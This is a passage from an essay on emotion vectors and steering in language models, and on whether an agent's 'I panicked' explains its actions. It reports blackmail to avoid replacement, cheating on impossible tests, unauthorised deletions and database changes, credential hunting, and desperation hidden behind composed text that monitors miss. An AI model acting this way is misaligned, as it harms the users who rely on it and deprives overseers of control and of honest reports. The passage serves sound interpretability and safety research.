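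Other teams have found similar directions in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for the same number of emotions in two small open models. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The correlation between this difference and human ratings peaked at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The difference between intense and mild emotions was much less stable. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 when using stories written by one of the models, but no more than 0.21 when using stories written by the other. Neither this paper nor *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) tested steering, so their results show that other models represent emotion words in a similar way, but not that this affects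 what those models do.

### Steering toward "desperate" and "calm"

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter article on the same research, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. The released version rarely does this.

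The "desperate" reading rose when Claude read the executive's pleading emails to a colleague. It rose again when Claude reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails. Steering toward "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering toward "calm" made it less common. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports blackmail rates of 72 per cent with "desperate" and zero with "calm".

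The second test used programming tasks that Claude could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for other lists. The "desperate" reading rose with each failure, peaked as Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. As the researchers steered more strongly toward "desperate", the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Steering toward "calm" lowered the rate.

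Adding a vector shows that it can cause cheating, but not that it did so in an unsteered run. An investigator also needs to know what happens without it. Crypto India Magazine reports that steering away from "desperate" also cut blackmail to zero, which, if correct, is stronger evidence than the rise to 72 per cent. But subtracting a fixed amount can push the activity well below its ordinary level. A better comparison would remove only what the situation had added.

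Steering can also change behaviour just by disturbing the model. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tested whether steering makes models choose harmful options. They did so in at most 1.5 per cent of trials without steering, 3 to 16 per cent with a fear vector, and 8 to 19 per cent with random directions, so the increase under the fear vector may not have been specific to fear. This is less of a worry for Sonnet 4.5, because steering with "desperate" and "calm" moved its behaviour in opposite directions, and a general disturbance would probably have moved it the same way both times.

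The results for other emotions don't support a simple rule that unpleasant emotions lead to bad behaviour. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount, Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" concept also increased blackmail, so nervousness may have been holding Claude back.

### What the researchers mean by an emotion

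Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people with an emotion and depend on these internal representations. They write that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". Their experiments measure what a representation does, which cannot show whether any experience accompanies it.

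In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscience writer Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" with the word "memory". People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without thinking that it remembers as a person does. Rust thinks a different word would have caused less confusion, but admits that good alternatives are hard to find. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused the company of anthropomorphising. Anthropic replies that "desperate" refers to a specific pattern of activity, and that anyone with access to the model can measure it and demonstrate its effects.

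That reply is a good one for "desperate" in these two tests. Calling the pattern "desperate" led to the prediction that Claude would cheat more when the pattern was stronger, and it did. Dennett justified the use of mental terms by successful predictions like this. But the reply applies only to words that somebody has tied to a measurement, so it doesn't help when an agent writes "I panicked" without having measured anything.

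### Desperate activity behind composed text

The researchers could increase cheating by reducing "calm" or increasing "desperate", but the two changes affected Claude's text differently. When they reduced "calm", Claude wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked itself, "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases Claude's reasoning showed no visible emotion and read as composed and methodical.

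An investigator therefore can't rule out such a state just because the reasoning the model wrote as it worked sounds calm. Software that scans for emotional language would miss these cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors, so that a jump in the "desperate" vector triggers a closer look at what the model is doing.

Calm text isn't evidence of hidden desperation, either. Claude wrote this way after researchers had added the vector from outside, and ordinary runs may look different. Anthropic examined ordinary runs of a more capable model in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of that model. When the model failed repeatedly at a task, negative emotion frequently appeared in its text as well as in its internal activity. In one run, a broken tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. As the internal "desperate"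 reading gradually rose, the model wrote matching comments in its code, such as "# This is getting desperate".

### Readings taken during an apology

Emotion vectors mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or about to write. While Claude reads a user's message, they tend to follow the user's emotions, and while it writes a story, they follow the character's. At the last token before Claude's reply, they already reflect the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at that token had a correlation of 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. They found no sign of a lasting mood stored in the model's activity, although Claude can keep track of an emotion by drawing on its earlier activity.

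A reading taken while an agent apologises will therefore mostly show the emotion of the apology. In the run with the broken tool, "frustrated" peaked early, when the first dozen commands returned nothing, and "sorry" rose at the end, while the model drafted and redrafted an apology for having no answer. Readings taken only from the end would have shown contrition but not why the agent had kept going.

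An investigator needs the reading from just before the harmful command. Anyone who has the model and the exact text can get it afterward by running the text through the model again. For Claude, only Anthropic can do this, and even Anthropic would need more than screenshots like Lemkin's, because the readings depend on everything in the context window.

### Relaxed models and deleted files

The system card for Mythos Preview also describes an experiment on actions much closer to those at Replit and PocketOS. Anthropic collected transcripts from its own staff's use of Claude in which the model had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a production database when the user's question called only for a diagnosis. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and let an early version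 of Mythos Preview continue while steering it with various vectors.

| Vectors added | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful character traits, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The researchers found the same pattern without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, readings were higher for pleasant emotions and lower for unpleasant ones than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. Anthropic suspects a parallel with people, who tend to brood and hesitate when they feel bad. On this account, the pleasant vectors push the model to act at once, while the unpleasant ones make it consider the risk first.

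Replit's agent said "I panicked," which suggests that alarm caused the deletion, but in Mythos Preview something like alarm made deletions less likely. The agent ran on earlier Claude models, which may have worked differently, and nobody measured them during Lemkin's session. Still, the agent changed a live database after an odd query result, so quite possibly it was not alarmed enough. If so, telling it to stay calm might make things worse. Telling it to be cautious and analytical would probably work better, though that isn't the same as adding a "cautious" vector.

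The finding also seems to conflict with the results for Sonnet 4.5, where "calm" reduced cheating and blackmail. The models differ, and so do the situations. In the coding tasks Claude was stuck and kept trying, and calm may help with that. In the destructive transcripts it had an easy action available and took it too quickly, which calm may make worse. Anyone using emotion vectors to prevent incidents would need to test them on the kind of incident they are worried about.

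Another experiment in the system card supports the idea that an unpleasant signal can restrain the model. Anthropic found a pattern it labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while Mythos Preview hunted for login credentials it had not been given. Moderately strengthening this pattern made the model refuse more often and search less. The ten emotion vectors closest to the pattern were all unpleasant and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged". But their similarity to it was only about 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so the pattern mostly represents something other than those emotions.

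### Peiris's objection

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different explanation of what the vectors represent. Peiris points out that a story about a desperate person contains a situation as well as a feeling, because the person has few options left and usually little time. A vector built from such stories picks up both. Perhaps Claude represents a situation such as "no permitted way forward", and the "desperate" vector responds to it only because people describe that situation in emotional words. In human writing, people with no options left often take extreme measures, so a model that has learned this pattern may cheat without anything that deserves to be called desperation. Steering with the "desperate" vector would still work, because the vector partly overlaps with the direction that leads to cheating.

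The Tylenol test fits this explanation as well as it fits Anthropic's, because the researchers changed only a fact about the situation. Peiris argues that several findings in the system card fit this explanation better than Anthropic's.

| Finding | Explained by emotion | Explained by situation |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" rises with each failure and falls when the model finds a shortcut | The shortcut brings relief | The model had no way forward and now has one |
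| "Paranoia" and "perfectionist" both reduce destructive actions | An emotion and a character trait happen to have the same effect | Both belong to situations that call for care |
| "Satisfied" rises while the model presents a wrong proof | The model takes the proof to be right | The model is presenting finished work |

The second row is Peiris's best evidence. If an emotion and a trait have the same effect, the cause is more likely to be something they share than anything specifically emotional. The third row is weaker evidence. It comes from a run in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved, settled for a trivial special case, and ended with an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

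Peiris also uses the model's cheating in a composed tone as evidence, arguing that real desperation should produce desperate text. But a person can be desperate and outwardly composed. At one point Peiris writes that steering toward desperation "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome". Anthropic reported nearly the opposite, that cheating increased while the tone sometimes stayed the same. Peiris may have meant that adding the "desperate" vector and removing the "calm" vector led to similar amounts of cheating in very different tones. That is true, but it doesn't show that either vector leaves behaviour unchanged.

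The two explanations are also closer than Peiris suggests. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes a view on which an emotion is a central state with regular causal links to perception, thought and behaviour, whatever it feels like. On that view, a state that arises when every permitted option has failed, and that leads to extreme measures, could count as desperation. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether emotion vectors capture everything that matters. If they don't, a monitor based on them will miss some dangerous behaviour.

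The explanations suggest different repairs. If desperation drives the cheating, it makes sense to train the model not to respond to failed tests with desperation. If the situation drives it, it makes more sense to give the model an acceptable way to stop. An engineer can try the second repair without first deciding which explanation is right, because a way to stop should also relieve desperation and so would probably help in either case. In Anthropic's later reruns of its cybersecurity incidents, the research model always quit within a few turns once it could end the task without penalty.

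### The tests that Peiris proposes

Anthropic studied Mythos Preview with emotion vectors and also with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the model's activity into many narrower patterns, called features. The autoencoder learns these features from the activity itself, so researchers don't have to start with a list of emotion words. In the system card, Anthropic reported only emotion vectors for the runs in which the model kept failing, and features but no emotion vectors for some runs in which the model hid what it had done.

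Peiris proposes applying both tools to the same runs. If the emotion readings stay flat in the runs that involve hiding while features connected with hiding are active, the emotion vectors miss something important. This would be a serious problem for monitoring based on emotions. Desperation could still play a part in the coding tasks, though, because different failures can have different causes.

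A second test is to check the order of events when a model fails and then cheats. If features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises, or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation accompanies the situation but doesn't cause the cheating. Earlier activation would be good evidence for that conclusion. Simultaneous activation would be weak evidence, because the model could represent the option of cheating from the start and still take it only once desperation had built up.

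### Keeping the situation the same

A more direct way to separate the explanations is to build a vector from examples that differ only in emotion. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment on Gemma 3 12B. The author wrote 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing one situation, once with desperation and once with calm, and used the difference between them to steer the model in a blackmail scenario like Anthropic's.

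| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with coherent text |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward calm | 0% | 73% |
| Toward calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Toward desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Strongly toward desperate | 0% | 7% |

The coherence column is essential because a model can't carry out blackmail if its text is incoherent. Incoherence explains the zero in the last row but not the result in the first row, where most of the text still made sense. Random directions of the same strength left no coherent text, which suggests that the calm direction did something specific.

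With 15 to 20 runs per condition, some of the differences are unreliable. If each condition had 15 runs, blackmail occurred in 10 without steering and 12 with steering toward desperate, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop to 2 with steering toward calm is much harder to attribute to chance. So the experiment is evidence that steering toward calm reduces blackmail in this model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of steering toward desperate.

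The result counts somewhat against Peiris, because the author had tried to hold the situation constant, but that is hard to do completely. A reader told that one of two people in the same position is desperate may assume that this person has fewer options, and the same assumption may affect the model's output. The author is about 80 per cent confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50 per cent confident that emotion explains it.

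Results from smaller models are less consistent. *Under Pressure* (2026) steered two of them on four questions that offered a choice between a shortcut and an honest approach. In a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the effects were reversed, with calm raising the probability from 15.8 to 27.2 per cent. Four questions are too few for a firm conclusion about either model, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a vector has the effect its name suggests.

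### States without a human counterpart

Even if the vectors do correspond to causes, their names may be wrong. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, another LessWrong post, argues that some of these states play roles in a model that no human emotion plays, and that words like "desperate" then mislead people. It bases this on two transcripts from Anthropic's blackmail scenario. When steered away from "calm", Claude wrote 1,431 words of reasoning full of distress and sent the threat with three minutes left. When steered toward "desperate", it wrote 781 words, considered its options in short points, and had four minutes left. The post argues that desperate people tend to reason badly, but Claude's reasoning stayed efficient, so "desperate" might be better understood as the pursuit of a goal under extreme constraints. The post suggests *protenus*, a Latin word for moving forward, as one possible new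 name.

Two transcripts are very little evidence, and a shorter plan isn't necessarily a better one. The contrast with people is also overstated, because someone deep in debt may plan a fraud with great care, and most of us would still call that person desperate. "Desperate" can describe a feeling or a situation with few options left, which may be why Anthropic's account and Peiris's are so hard to tell apart. "Panicked" is narrower because it implies a loss of control, which doesn't fit Claude's composed cheating.

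The names can be misleading in other ways. Ferrara, who found that models did not report an injected "pain" state, also compared the direction for that state with others in Llama 3.1 8B. It was more similar to joy (0.24) than to anger (0.16), the reverse of what most readers would expect from the word "pain". Sofroniew and colleagues chose their 171 words in advance, so their method could only find states that resemble something on the list. If a model had a state with no human name, its activity would show up as a mixture of the nearest emotions, or not at all.

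A new word such as *Protenus* would avoid some false associations, but it would lose the useful ones for anyone who hasn't read the post. An engineer who reads that an agent was desperate will ask what it was trying to do and what was stopping it, which are the right questions about an agent that cheats on an impossible task.

### Testing "I panicked" in a replay

Investigators can use these methods to check an agent's claim that it panicked. In a case like Replit's, they would rerun the session many times from the point where the database appeared empty, then separate the runs in which the agent changed the database from those in which it stopped to check.

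Anthropic's "afraid" vector would be a reasonable measure of panic, since adding it to the model's activations makes the model more likely to write "panic" and "terror". The investigator would measure the vector's strength just before each command, then repeat the runs while subtracting the vector, and again while subtracting random vectors of the same size. In other runs, the investigator would leave the activations unchanged and give the agent a simple way to report the problem and wait.

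| Result | Meaning for "I panicked" | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| "Afraid" is higher before deletions, and subtracting it prevents many of them | It names a contributing cause | Train the model on alarming results |
| "Relaxed" is higher before deletions, and subtracting it prevents many of them | It has the cause backwards | Make the agent think before it changes data |
| Subtracting either vector makes no difference, but a way to stop does | The situation mattered more than the emotion | Build in a way to report and wait |
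| None of these changes makes a difference | It names nothing that the test can find | Look for the fault that made the database appear empty |

More than one row could be true. To run the test on Lemkin's session, Anthropic would need the full text from Replit. Outsiders could run the same test on an open model such as Gemma, but they would learn only about Gemma's deletions, not the one in July 2025.
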